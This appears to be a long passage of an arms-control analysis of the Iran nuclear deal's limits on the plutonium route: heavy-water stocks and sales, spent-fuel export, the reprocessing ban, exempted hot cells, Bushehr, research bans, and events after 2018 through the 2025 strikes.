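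Republicans in Congress objected that the purchase subsidised Iran's nuclear programme and would encourage it to make more heavy water. Albright and Stricker agreed, and said the United States had not needed the water. Oak Ridge wanted only six tonnes and had awarded a Canadian company the contract in late 2015, but cancelled it within weeks in favour of the Iranian supply. Stephen Mull, a State Department official, told a Senate committee that Canada had stopped production in 1997 and sold heavy water only sporadically. Albright and Stricker (2016), in *State Department's Questionable Testimony on U.S. Heavy Water Purchase from Iran*, answered that Canada had a huge stockpile to sell and that Iran had charged 10 to 20 percent less than the market price.

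The critics also calculated that Iran sold the water for less than it cost to make, which seems at odds with calling the sale a subsidy. But if Iran was going to run the plant anyway, any income was better than pouring the surplus away. At the American price, even a full year's output would have brought in only a little over $7 million. The critics had a stronger argument when they said that a market, and the standing of a legitimate nuclear supplier, gave Iran a reason to keep producing.

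Defenders of the purchase saw it as a cheap way to keep the deal working. In *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, April 27*, Davenport and Thielmann argued that buying the excess served the United States' interest in keeping Iran's stock low. They warned against an amendment by Senator Tom Cotton that would have stopped the government from using certain funds to buy more heavy water. Iran might treat such a ban as a new nuclear sanction, which under the deal would give it grounds to stop complying.

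Russia took the rest of the heavy water stored in Oman. Two flights delivered 38 tonnes between 13 and 20 September, the head of Russia's state nuclear corporation told an IAEA conference, according to TASS. Russia paid in natural uranium, its ambassador in Tehran confirmed in *Russia preparing to transfer naturally enriched uranium to Iran* (TASS, 2017). The IAEA reported that inspectors verified the arrival of 125.4 tonnes of uranium on 8 February 2017. A month earlier, *AP Exclusive* (Jahn, 2017) had put the amount at 116 tonnes.

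Iran had thus traded surplus heavy water, an input to the plutonium route, for natural uranium, the raw material for the uranium route. The shipment contained about 890 kg of uranium-235, or more than 35 significant quantities, but at its natural concentration of 0.7 percent. Iran could not have turned the uranium into bomb material without breaking the deal's enrichment limits. The other powers approved the exchange, which was reasonable only as long as those limits held.

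### The second overshoot

The stock of heavy water inside Iran reached the limit again that autumn, when the IAEA measured 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, raised the matter with Salehi on 2 November. By 8 November the stock had risen to 130.1 tonnes.

Albright and Stricker called this a deliberate violation because Iran had exceeded the limit after a warning. The amounts make it look less defiant. The stock grew by about a tenth of a tonne in those two weeks, when the plant's average rate for the year would have added about a tonne, so Iran had probably slowed the plant or stopped it for a time. But the excess was worth about $27,000 at the American price, and Iran could have diluted it with ordinary water at no risk to anyone. Since Iran could easily have stayed within the limit, it may have been making a point.

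Iran was certainly preparing a legal argument. On 7 November, the day before the second reading, it asked the IAEA to tell member states that its surplus was for sale, and attached a certificate of quality. The IAEA published the request as *Communication en date du 7 novembre 2016 reçue de la mission permanente* (2016). In it, Iran invoked paragraph 14 and stated that it had made its excess available for export. If "made available" means only offered for sale, Iran had met its obligation by sending the letter.

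The American ambassador to the IAEA, Laura Holgate, rejected this. She told the agency's board on 17 November that advertising the water "without removing it from Iran" did not meet the commitment, according to *UN watchdog chides Iran on nuclear deal* (Sturdee, 2016), though a week earlier State Department spokesman Mark Toner had said he was "not sure whether that constitutes a formal violation". Amano (2016), in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to IAEA Board of Governors*, noted that the stock had exceeded 130 tonnes for the second time and asked Iran to avoid such situations in future.

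Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, also argued that the 130 tonnes was "only an estimate", so going 1 or 2 percent over was allowable, according to Financial Tribune's *Heavy Water Limit Not Violated*. That margin would be 1.3 to 2.6 tonnes, enough to cover both overshoots. The word "estimated" gives this argument some support. But nothing in paragraph 14 sets the margin at 2 percent rather than 5 or 10, and a limit with an unwritten margin is very hard to enforce.

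Iran meanwhile offered to send 5 tonnes of heavy water abroad, as Holgate wanted, then added another 6. Inspectors sealed all 11 tonnes, which left on 19 November, and the IAEA verified them at their destination on 6 December. The agency did not name the country, but the shipment matched one to Oman that Iran had already announced, according to Reuters' *U.N. nuclear watchdog confirms Iran shipped sensitive material abroad*.

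### Did unsold water have to leave?

In March 2017 Najafi set out Iran's position in a letter published as IAEA's *Communication datée du 3 mars 2017 reçue de la mission permanente* (2017). He wrote that nothing in the JCPOA obliged Iran to ship out heavy water that it had put on the market but not yet sold, and he repeated this at a board meeting a few days later. The American envoy, Andrew Schofer, replied that the deal barred Iran for 15 years from accumulating heavy water and that any excess had to leave the country, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Meets, Discusses Iran*. RFE/RL's *Iran Takes Stand On Nuclear Deal Provision That Clashes With U.S. View* noted that the disagreement could lead to a confrontation, since the new Trump administration had promised strict enforcement.

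Iran has the better argument on paragraph 14 alone, because a seller can make something available without moving it and can't deliver it to a buyer who doesn't exist. But the main text of the deal also rules out "accumulation of heavy water in Iran" for 15 years, and Iran had itself agreed to the January 2016 decision, under which unsold water went abroad. Iran's reading would also have made the limit depend on the market, since Iran could have kept everything it made in a year with no buyers.

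Commentators sympathetic to Iran thought the Americans were being unfair. *Iran Questions Need to Ship Unsold Heavy Water*, an Antiwar.com article, argued that the clause was meant to give Iran an export market for an expensive plant it had already built, and that American sanctions were scaring buyers away. The trouble over the American payment suggests that the argument was partly right. But it explains only why Iran had a surplus, not why the surplus had to stay in Iran.

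Iran did not act on its interpretation that year. In June 2017, it was preparing to send another 20 tonnes of heavy water abroad, according to a Reuters report carried by Kayhan Life (2017).

### Counting by location or by ownership

Whether the overshoots were trivial depends on whether the water in Oman counts. The table below reworks Albright and Stricker's figures, in tonnes. It adds the delivery to Russia, which they could not confirm, and the IAEA's reading from February 2017. The first row may be a few tonnes too high, because nobody published how much the plant made in the weeks around Implementation Day.

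| Date | In Iran | In Oman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January 2016 | about 181 | 0 | about 181 |
| 17 February 2016 | 130.9 | 50 | 180.9 |
| 24 February 2016 | 110.9 | 70 | 180.9 |
| 9 May 2016 | 116.7 | 70 | 186.7 |
| 30 August 2016 | 126.5 | 38 | 164.5 |
| 8 November 2016 | 130.1 | 0 | 130.1 |
| 14 February 2017 | 124.2 | 11 | 135.2 |

If only the heavy water in Iran is counted, Iran exceeded the limit twice, by 0.9 and 0.1 tonnes. If all the heavy water it owned is counted, Iran was over the limit from January until September, by 57 tonnes in May, nearly enough to fill another reactor like the one planned for Arak. Albright and Stricker (2017) argued in *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* that ownership was the reasonable measure, and that Iran should not send water abroad until it had a buyer. Iran seems to have counted by ownership too, at least when talking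 to its own public. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Kamalvandi gave the stock as 170 tonnes in August 2016, when only about 126 tonnes were in the country.

The main text favours measuring by location, because it bars accumulation "in Iran". Measuring by location also makes sense if the worry is that Iran might suddenly try to make plutonium quickly, since water in Oman cannot cool a reactor in Iran. But heavy water is easy to move. If two flights could take 38 tonnes to Russia, a few more could have brought all 70 tonnes back to Iran. Storage abroad therefore protects the other parties only if the host refuses to return the material, or if inspectors would notice it leaving.

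Neither safeguard was strong in 2016. The Joint Commission had made the storage subject to IAEA verification, but Albright and Stricker learned from American officials that inspectors were not monitoring the first 70 tonnes in person. Inspectors did check the next 11 tonnes. Stricker (2019) was still urging the US government to press the IAEA to account for any heavy water left in Oman.

The arrangement could also have set a precedent. One reviewer of Albright and Stricker's work asked whether Iran might store enriched uranium abroad on the same terms, without selling it. That would have been far more dangerous, because enriched uranium is much closer to a weapon than heavy water is.

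### A plant that kept running

The limit applied to the stock, but the plant went on adding to it. Albright and Stricker calculated that Iran made 19.8 tonnes in the 264 days from 17 February to 8 November 2016. That gives

19.8 ÷ 264 × 365 ≈ 27.4 tonnes a year.

The stock readings in their table add up to slightly less, 19.2 tonnes, or about 26.5 a year. Either figure is well above what anyone had declared. The IAEA listed the plant's capacity as 16 tonnes a year, and Najafi complained in his letter that Iran had declared 20. Albright and Stricker explain the higher output by saying that Iran had added a second production line. In 2010 South Korea had seized equipment bound for the plant, in quantities that suggested Iran meant to double the plant's size.

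When Iran produces 27 tonnes a year, selling 20 tonnes makes room under the limit for about nine months of production. The 11 tonnes it sent to Oman in November made room for less than five months. The 70 tonnes sold to the United States and Russia equalled about two and a half years of production.

In April 2016, Davenport and Thielmann forecast that the American purchase of 32 tonnes would keep Iran below the limit for two years, or for more than four if Russia also bought 40 tonnes. Iran reached the limit in six months, even with the Russian sale. They had assumed that the plant made 16 tonnes a year. They had also treated the 32 tonnes as leaving Iran, but that water was already in Oman, so selling it did not reduce the stock in Iran.

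Further sales were unlikely to keep up with production. Iran hoped to sell about 20 tonnes a year, which would still have left a surplus of about seven. Heinonen described a small and saturated market, in which India was also trying to sell its excess. Moniz had said that the United States would not be buying "forever". Its one purchase, of 32 tonnes, had covered a substantial part of American demand for the year. A reactor does not use up heavy water as it does fuel, so even the new reactor would have needed only small amounts after its first load.

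Albright and Stricker (2016) acknowledged in *U.S. Purchase of Iran's Heavy Water* that the deal did not explicitly ban extra production as long as Iran found foreign buyers. Requiring Iran to stop the plant at 130 tonnes, or to dilute anything above that, would have removed the need for buyers and for storage in Oman, and prevented most of the argument. Iran would have found either requirement harder to accept, since it wanted to keep the plant running and sell what it made. The agreed arrangement worked only while someone kept taking the surplus. In November 2019, with the plant still running, the IAEA (2019) measured Iran's stock at 131.5 tonnes.

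## Spent-fuel export and the ban on reprocessing

The redesigned Arak reactor would still have made about 1.1 kg of plutonium per cycle, so the JCPOA required Iran to send the spent fuel abroad. It also barred Iran from reprocessing, which is needed to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel before it can be used in a weapon.

Each of these two measures was a backup in case the redesign or the other measure failed. If Iran had raised the reactor's power in breach of the deal, it would still have needed a reprocessing plant to extract the extra plutonium. If it had secretly built such a plant, it would have had very little spent fuel from Arak to process. Iran also had spent fuel from the Russian-built power station at Bushehr, and the deal restricted that fuel much less.

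### Sending Arak's fuel abroad

Paragraph 11 of Annex I (EEAS text) covers all spent fuel from the redesigned reactor "regardless of its origin", including both fuel made in Iran and the foreign first load. For the reactor's lifetime, spent fuel must leave Iran within a year of coming out of the reactor, "or whenever deemed to be safe for transfer by the recipient country".

If the reactor had used one load of fuel a year and Iran had shipped the spent fuel abroad promptly, Iran would never have held more than about 2.2 kg of Arak plutonium, half in the reactor and half in the cooling pool. Even if the reactor had run continuously, the peak would have been under 3 kg, well short of the 8 kg significant quantity.

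The wording about safety weakens the one-year deadline, because spent fuel has to cool before transport. Ahmad and colleagues note that operators usually let power-station fuel cool for five years. If the recipient had insisted on five years for Arak, about 6.5 kg of plutonium would have built up in Iran if the reactor used one load a year, or over 8 kg if it ran without pause. This delay was avoidable, because fuel can travel sooner if each cask carries less of it, and a load from Arak weighed only about a third of a tonne. The Princeton group thought Russia could easily add Arak's fuel to the shipments it was due to collect from Bushehr.

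Annex I does not name a recipient for the spent fuel and leaves the details to contracts the parties had not yet concluded. Iran would have had to find a government willing to take its nuclear waste, which is harder than finding a taker for heavy water.

The IAEA could have verified this clause easily by counting the fuel assemblies as they left the reactor and the country, since each load would have contained only about 78. A missed shipment would have been obvious years before Iran had enough plutonium for a bomb.

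### The reprocessing ban

The United States had wanted Iran to give up reprocessing since the 1970s, when the two countries were allies. In *How to Ensure Iran Never Resumes Reprocessing*, Nowrouzzadeh and Turner (2017) write that the Shah insisted on Iran's right to reprocess and that the governments did not formally settle the dispute until the JCPOA.

Under paragraphs 18 to 20, for 15 years Iran would not reprocess spent fuel, research reprocessing, or build or acquire a plant capable of it. The ban also covers plants capable of reprocessing "fertile targets", materials such as natural uranium placed in a reactor to absorb neutrons. Without those words, Iran could have irradiated uranium in the new reactor's test channels and argued that it was not fuel.

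Paragraph 25 barred Iran from producing, seeking or acquiring separated plutonium for the same 15 years, so Iran could not buy it either. Paragraph 24 covered the next step towards a weapon. It banned making plutonium or uranium metal, research on their metallurgy, and casting or machining them. This restricted the uranium route as well, since a bomb core of either material is normally metal. The one exception was research on uranium-metal fuel for the old research reactor in Tehran, which Iran could propose after 10 years and begin if the Joint Commission approved.

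The deal also limited what Iran could learn from its own spent fuel. Reactor operators need to examine fuel after use, and some tests involve cutting it up or treating it chemically, which would have given Iranian staff experience relevant to reprocessing. Iran could do only non-destructive tests, and only at Arak. The other parties offered their own laboratories for destructive tests, with Iranian specialists present.

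Paragraph 19 lets Iran keep producing medical isotopes as an exception to the ban. Producers make some of these by irradiating small pieces of enriched uranium and then extracting them chemically, behind shielding. This work uses some of the same skills and equipment as plutonium separation, and the negotiators dealt with that overlap mainly by limiting the size of the equipment.

### Nineteen oversized hot cells

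A hot cell is a shielded chamber in which staff handle radioactive material by remote control. For 15 years, paragraph 21 limits new and existing cells to less than 6 cubic metres, about the volume of a cube 1.8 metres on each side, unless the Joint Commission approves a larger one. That is enough space to produce isotopes, but it would be cramped for processing hundreds of kilograms of spent fuel.

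Iran already had cells larger than the limit. The Joint Commission approved 19 of them on 14 January 2016, two days before the limit took effect. The volumes below are calculated from the dimensions in its decision.

| Site | Cells | Volume of each | Interconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tehran Research Reactor | 2 | 16 m³ | no |
| Tehran radio-medicine complex | 3 | 47 m³ | yes |
| Tehran radio-medicine complex | 6 | 12 m³ | yes |
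| Karaj radio-medicine complex | 8 | 9 m³ | yes |

The three largest cells form a connected space of about 140 cubic metres, more than 20 times the limit. Albright and Stricker revealed the exemption in September 2016. They warned that Iran could misuse such cells to separate plutonium secretly, mostly on a small scale, and asked whether the IAEA regularly inspected all of them. In a follow-up, the Institute for Science and International Security's *In Response to Reactions over Our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, they called the exemption a more surprising concession than the Commission's concession on enriched uranium waste.

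The decision states that Iran had declared the five cells in the first two rows to the IAEA and operated them under its monitoring, but does not mention any earlier monitoring of the other 14. It makes all the approvals subject to continuing IAEA checks that Iran used the cells only for the listed purposes, which were isotope work and, in the first five, non-destructive fuel testing.

The exemption is defensible because closing the cells would have interrupted the production of medical isotopes. But it replaced a limit on size with a limit on use, which takes repeated visits to check instead of a single measurement.

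In September, the IAEA (2016) reported that Iran had done no reprocessing-related work at any of its declared facilities. The agency repeated the finding in November 2020 and specified that it included the exempted cells. Neither report could rule out work at a site Iran had not declared.

*Plutonium* argues that outsiders would probably detect a secret reprocessing plant because such plants are large and have distinctive signatures. Ahmad and colleagues were less sure, and allowed that a small "quick and dirty" plant was theoretically possible. But even a well-hidden plant would need spent fuel, which inspectors were already counting.

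If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, it would first ask Iran for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access, and the two sides had 14 days to agree on how to settle the matter. The Joint Commission then had seven days to advise what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it, for a total of 24 days. A decision needed the votes of five of the Commission's eight members, so the United States, the three European governments and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Although Iran could delete a computer file in seconds, it could hardly dismantle a reprocessing plant and remove every trace of radioactivity in 24 days.

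### What expires and what doesn't

The clauses differ in how long they last and in how firmly Iran committed itself:

| Clause | Paragraph | Firm commitment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Arak's spent fuel | 11 | reactor's lifetime | |
| Export all other spent fuel | 17 | none | an intention from the start |
| No reprocessing, research or plants | 18–20 | 15 years | Iran "does not intend" to |
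| Hot-cell limit | 21 | 15 years | nothing stated |
| No plutonium or uranium metal | 24 | 15 years | nothing stated |
| No separated plutonium | 25 | 15 years | nothing stated |
| Enrich only with gas centrifuges | 81 | 10 years | nothing stated |
| Approval for new centrifuge prototypes | 43 | 10 years | nothing stated |
| No work on designing a bomb | 82 | no end date | |

The 15-year terms run to January 2031. Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, objected that the plutonium restrictions would then become voluntary and that Iran could change its stated intentions. The Cipher Brief's *Don’t Rely on Iran’s Good Intentions* makes the same objection and includes the disposal of spent fuel among the commitments that become voluntary. But Iran must export Arak's spent fuel for as long as the reactor runs, and export from the other reactors was never a commitment, because paragraph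 17 stated only an intention. Supporters of the deal also blurred this distinction between obligation and intention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016) lists shipping out "all spent fuel from reactors" among the things Iran must do.

The critics are right about reprocessing itself. After January 2031, Iran could have built a reprocessing plant under inspection without violating the JCPOA, so the other parties would have had no violation to bring to the dispute procedure.

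Nowrouzzadeh and Turner replied that Iran would then have to develop reprocessing from scratch, under monitoring that continued past 2031, and that other countries had decided the technology was not worth having. They thought the ban might therefore last in practice. *Plutonium* similarly estimates that Iran would need several years to build both its own plutonium-producing reactors and a plant to separate the plutonium.

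The reply is strong for Arak because Iran would have exported the spent fuel. After 15 years of exports, Iran would have entered 2031 with 2 or 3 kg of Arak plutonium in the country and would have had to keep exporting. It would have had little to reprocess in a new plant until it had a bigger reactor, unless it used fuel from Bushehr.

### Bushehr

Bushehr is a 3,000-MWt light-water reactor that has supplied electricity since 2011. *Plutonium* puts the reactor's output at about 200 kg of plutonium a year, which is 25 significant quantities and roughly 180 times what the redesigned Arak reactor would have made. The guide treats this as little cause for concern because Iran had agreed to return all Russian-origin spent fuel to Russia, and because inspectors would very probably detect any diversion.

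That agreement was a separate contract with Russia. As Chin and Lincy pointed out, the JCPOA did not itself stop Iran from keeping Bushehr's fuel. The deal thus required Iran to export spent fuel from Arak, the smaller source of plutonium, but only stated an intent to export it from Bushehr, the larger one.

Bushehr's spent fuel had not gone back to Russia by 2026. The head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, said that the plant held 210 tonnes of spent fuel and another 72 tonnes of nuclear fuel, according to The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (2026). An opinion article, The Moscow Times' *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War* (2026), notes that 210 tonnes is about what a reactor of this type would have discharged since 2011, so the fuel had accumulated. Cooling time cannot explain all of this accumulation,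 since the oldest fuel had been out of the reactor for far more than five years.

Henry Sokolski, a longtime critic of nuclear exports, estimates in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Something to Talk About* that Bushehr has produced about 2,100 kg of plutonium, enough for more than 200 bombs at 10 kg each. The total is plausible because it is about 1 percent of the spent fuel, but it is little guide to how soon Iran could use any of the plutonium. Sokolski thinks it could be soon, because Iranian scientists separated plutonium on a laboratory scale decades ago and so would not be starting from scratch. They would still have a long way to go from laboratory work to a working plant that can handle tonnes of power-station fuel.

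The Moscow Times article says the plutonium is highly unlikely to be used in weapons, partly because reactor-grade plutonium is poorly suited to bombs. That reason is weak, since such plutonium can still be used in a bomb. The article's other reason, that Iran would need complex reprocessing facilities, is much stronger.

Iran could also get purer plutonium from Bushehr by unloading fuel early. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that one annual reload, removed after several months, would contain about 50 kg of weapon-grade plutonium. Operators unloaded fuel after only two months in 2012, apparently because of metal fragments in the cooling water. The IAEA seems not to have been fully informed, and the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* records some international concern about this. Nothing suggests that Iran diverted the fuel, but the episode shows that early unloading can have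 an innocent cause, which would make it harder to tell whether a future unloading was meant to obtain plutonium.

Even if Russia had complied fully, Bushehr would have kept a large stock of plutonium. If each year's fuel had cooled for five years before leaving, the pool would always have held about 1,000 kg, or 125 significant quantities. Export limits the stock at a power reactor but cannot bring it near zero. The ban on reprocessing and the speed of inspection mattered more at Bushehr than export did.

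Sokolski writes that IAEA cameras at Bushehr recorded for 90 days before inspectors could see the footage. The agency's upper estimate for turning spent fuel into plutonium metal in existing plants is also 90 days. Inspectors would almost certainly have found out that fuel was missing, but possibly too late. The IAEA later asked for cameras that transmit images every few minutes, and Iran refused. Exchange Monitor's *Iran nuclear plant debate revives calls for tighter spent fuel safeguards* reports that Sokolski, in a July 2026 exchange with the Iranian scholar Sasan Karimi, noted that Iran had accepted similar surveillance at the Natanz enrichment plant. Karimi thinks the risk is exaggerated.

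Sokolski also proposes that a Gulf state such as Saudi Arabia pay to ship Bushehr's spent fuel to Russia after three years of cooling. At the reactor's rated output, that would still leave about 600 kg of plutonium in the pool.

The amount could grow, since the reactor for a second unit is more than 60 percent complete, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom continuing work for Iran’s Bushehr units 2 and 3*. Yet *Addressing Iran’s Plutonium Pathway* (Schiff, 2026) points out that the memorandum the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 to end their war does not mention reprocessing. The memorandum left enrichment and other nuclear issues for a final agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, so negotiators could still address reprocessing there.

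### Enrichment methods Iran had not built

The JCPOA capped Iran's enrichment capacity by limiting its number of centrifuges, which would not have constrained a laser enrichment plant. Paragraph 81 therefore required that, for 10 years, all of Iran's work on separating uranium isotopes, including research, use gas centrifuges. A footnote lists the excluded methods, among them lasers, electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion, and adds "other such processes that separate uranium isotopes". Because the footnote defines the excluded methods by what they do, Iran could not have escaped the clause by inventing a new method.

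The 10 years ended in January 2026. Chin and Lincy noted that Iran could then use any enrichment method, but the deal's other uranium limits were to last five years longer. Until 2031, a laser plant would still have had to be at Natanz, enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and stay within the 300 kg stock limit. In 2026, Iran would have gained only the right to develop the technology.

Iran agreed to give the IAEA access to check compliance with paragraph 81. Inspectors can recognise the equipment, and experiments with uranium may leave particles that they can find by swabbing surfaces. Research that does not involve handling uranium is much harder to find.

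### Limits on research

Paragraph 82 bans work that Iran would need to design a bomb. It covers computer models of nuclear explosive devices, certain detonation systems, the instruments for recording such explosions, and explosively driven neutron sources. In a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Albright (2017) credited this part of the deal, known as Section T, with closing a loophole in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty forbids Iran to make nuclear weapons but does not specify which preparatory work is banned.

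Amano, then head of the IAEA, said of Section T in September 2017 that "our tools are limited", because Iran had not promised to declare anything, accept safeguards or give access under that section. Russia maintained that the IAEA had no authority under Section T, according to The Algemeiner's *Head of UN Watchdog Highlights Serious Gap in Iran Nuclear Deal Verification*.

In *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, Blanc (2017) thought the problem was manageable. He reported that the IAEA believed it could do 90 to 95 percent of its task under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access than ordinary safeguards. For the rest, it could use the 24-day procedure. Agency officials also wanted Iran to declare its past work and equipment, and the parties to agree on a list of suspect equipment. Blanc doubted that Iran's declaration would be honest, and feared that a precise list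 would in effect permit anything just below its thresholds.

His argument about the IAEA's legal powers is convincing, but the 90 to 95 percent figure measures how much of the task the agency had authority to do. Inspectors with full authority to enter a building may still not find a computer model. Heinonen, the former head of IAEA inspections, told The Algemeiner that such activities were "extremely difficult to verify" because they involve no nuclear material and have no easily recognisable signature. Detonation equipment at least takes up space and may have to be imported. Some of it has civilian uses, such as oil exploration, so the Joint Commission could approve it for non-nuclear purposes. The text provides no such exception for computer models of a bomb.

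In practice, inspectors would have needed a tip from intelligence or a defector to find banned work. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* accepts this but argues that the ban would be very useful after such a tip. Iran could not claim that a bomb simulation was for some other purpose, because the simulation itself would be the breach. The other parties would only have had to show that it existed. By late 2017, none of them had publicly presented evidence that Iran was doing banned work.

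The Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran's Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy* noted that the secretive Joint Commission could approve larger hot cells, research on uranium-metal fuel, new centrifuge tests and even detonators for civilian use, and that the public might never find out.

With centrifuges, the negotiators took the opposite approach to computer modelling. Paragraph 43 lets Iran keep designing new types by computer, including at universities, but for 10 years it could not build a prototype for mechanical testing without the Joint Commission's approval. Centrifuges have a civilian use, and Iran would not have accepted a ban on studying them. Inspectors also could not have enforced such a ban, because nobody can reliably monitor simulations at every Iranian university. Proposed limits on AI research often have the same problem. Building a prototype, however, requires rotor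 tubes, and the IAEA was to keep an inventory of those for 20 years. But Iran could still spend the whole decade improving its designs and have the best of them ready to build when the approval requirement ended in January 2026.

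## What happened to the plutonium limits after 2018

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began dropping them step by step, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the deal altogether. By June 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, but it had no working reactor at Arak and no known reprocessing plant.

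### The redesign without the United States

The planned redesign of the Arak reactor would cut its plutonium output by more than four-fifths. China and the United States jointly led the working group on the redesign until 2018, when Britain took over the American role. Britain could supply engineers and a co-chair, but it could not protect foreign companies from American sanctions for working on the reactor. The project therefore depended on sanctions waivers, which the Trump administration renewed for a few months at a time. On 27 May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the Arak waiver would end, and gave companies 60 days to wind up their work or face sanctions.

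Kamalvandi, the spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in March 2021 that the redesign of the Arak reactor had slowed after the American withdrawal but that the Chinese had carried on, according to Iran International's *Iran Prepares To Revive Arak Nuclear Reactor, With Chinese Help Or Alone*. He said Iran could finish the reactor without the Americans, and without the Chinese if necessary.

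Iran also had the option of going back to the original IR-40 design. President Hassan Rouhani threatened in July 2019 to do so if the other parties did not keep their commitments, and Iran's parliament later asked the atomic energy organisation to look into it. Kamalvandi replied in 2021 that the organisation's experts thought the redesigned reactor was better for research, and that a reactor like the original would have to "start from scratch in another location".

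That is hard to reconcile with what Salehi, the head of the same organisation, said in January 2019. He claimed that Iran had imported a second set of tubes for the IR-40's calandria, the vessel that Iran had removed in 2016. Albright and Faragasso wrote in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* that the claim raised the question of whether Iran had begun building a second calandria that could hold natural uranium. That question was still unresolved when they wrote in June 2025.

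Even if Salehi was telling the truth, the tubes were much less useful than a spare reactor core, because they have to sit inside a large vessel that Iran would still have had to build and install. With the tubes in store, Iran could have avoided a search for a foreign supplier, which could have taken a long time under sanctions. But it would still have needed most of the 1.5 to 2.5 years estimated in the Belfer Center's guide to the deal for making and installing a new core.

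Both officials also had reasons to slant their statements. Salehi wanted to show Iranians that he had not given up the reactor. Kamalvandi, who in 2015 had said Iran could return to the old design in less than two years, was by 2021 resisting a parliament that wanted him to do so. What Iran built is better evidence than either statement, and everything inspectors saw at Arak after 2019 was for the redesigned reactor.

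### Heavy water that nobody could count

In early May 2019 the United States announced that it would no longer tolerate Iran storing heavy water above the 130-tonne limit abroad. This closed the outlet in Oman that Iran had used since 2016. On 8 May, Iran said it would stop observing the limits on its stocks of heavy water and enriched uranium.

The 131.5 tonnes the IAEA measured that November was therefore a deliberate breach, unlike the 2016 overshoots, which Iran had disputed. But Iran was only 1.5 tonnes over the limit, about three weeks' production at the plant's 2016 rate, even though it had renounced the limit six months earlier.

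We can learn little from the number about the following years. The IAEA last checked the heavy-water plant in February 2021, and in June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment the agency had installed under the deal. The agency has said it will never be able to reconstruct what Iran produced during the gap in monitoring. Satellite images showed the plant still running in the spring of 2025. If it ran throughout those four years and four months at its listed capacity of 16 tonnes a year, it made about 70 tonnes of heavy water, and at the 2016 rate it made nearly 120. Iran may have sold some of this, but either amount would fill at least one reactor of the kind planned for Arak, so Iran may have ended up far above the limit.

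IAEA inspectors lost access to the heavy-water plant in 2021 but kept visiting the reactor beside it until 14 May 2025, because different agreements covered the two sites. Their right to measure the heavy water came from the JCPOA and ended when Iran stopped applying that deal. Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, which dates from 1974, gave them no routine access to the plant, because heavy water is not nuclear material and the IAEA does not class the plant as a nuclear facility. The 1974 agreement still covered the reactor, which is a declared nuclear facility even though Iran never finished it.

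Monitoring of hot cells also continued only in part. In May 2025, inspectors were still visiting three Tehran sites relevant to reprocessing, but since February 2021 they had been unable to check how Iran used the oversized cells that the Joint Commission had approved at two locations.

In February 2021, Iran also stopped giving early notice of new reactors. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to give the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran went back to the older rule, which normally requires this information only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Reactors take years to build, so Iran could finish most of one before it had to declare it. The IAEA maintains that Iran had no right to make the change.

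### Start dates that kept slipping

When Kamalvandi spoke in March 2021, Iran was about to begin cold tests at Arak, which run the fluid and cooling circuits without nuclear fuel. He expected full commissioning later that year, but the date moved to 2023. In August 2024, Iran told the IAEA that it expected to commission the reactor in 2025 and start operating it in 2026.

Inspectors saw little sign that Iran was rushing work at Arak. In May 2024 the IAEA (2024) reported "minor civil construction work" at the site. A year later it used the same words and noted no significant change since its previous report.

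Work on the fuel was further along. By 2023 Iran had made dummy fuel assemblies for testing, using its own IR-20 design. In May 2024 it began converting 650 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 5 percent, into oxide for Arak's fuel. A year later the fuel plant had received 368 kg of uranium as oxide and turned 129 kg of it into pellets. A full core of the type described in Annex I holds about 310 kg of uranium, so Iran had enough pellets for roughly two-fifths of a core.

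The best evidence that the redesign outlived the deal is that Iran was still making enriched fuel for Arak four years after it stopped applying the JCPOA. It would have had no use for that fuel in the IR-40. This does not prove that Iran was following every detail, because the agency's category of "up to 5 percent" includes uranium enriched above Annex I's limit of 3.67 percent. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the redesigned reactor's power remained at 40 MWt. That is probably a mistake, since Annex I allows no more than 20 MWt and the number in the name IR-20 appears to give the reactor's power, as it did in IR-40.

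### The strikes of June 2025 and March 2026

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and struck the Arak reactor on 19 June. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the Israeli military said it had aimed at "the structure of the reactor's core seal", which it called a key component in plutonium production. Nuclear Engineering International wrote that the purpose of the strike was to prevent Iran from restoring the reactor.

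Satellite images from that day show a hole in the containment dome. Albright and Faragasso concluded that the strike had probably destroyed the reactor, though they could not tell whether it had seriously damaged the reactor pool. The strike released no radiation because Iran had not loaded any fuel. In 2013, diplomats had foreseen a chance to attack the reactor before it was fuelled, and repeated delays kept that chance open for another decade.

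The strikes also severely damaged the last of the heavy-water plant's three production stages, while the rest appeared intact. The IAEA assessed in September 2025 that the plant had been running before the attacks and had not run since.

The agency had by then withdrawn all its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president had signed a law suspending cooperation with it. On 9 September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. But that autumn France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the JCPOA's dispute procedure to restore the UN Security Council resolutions of 2006 to 2010, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

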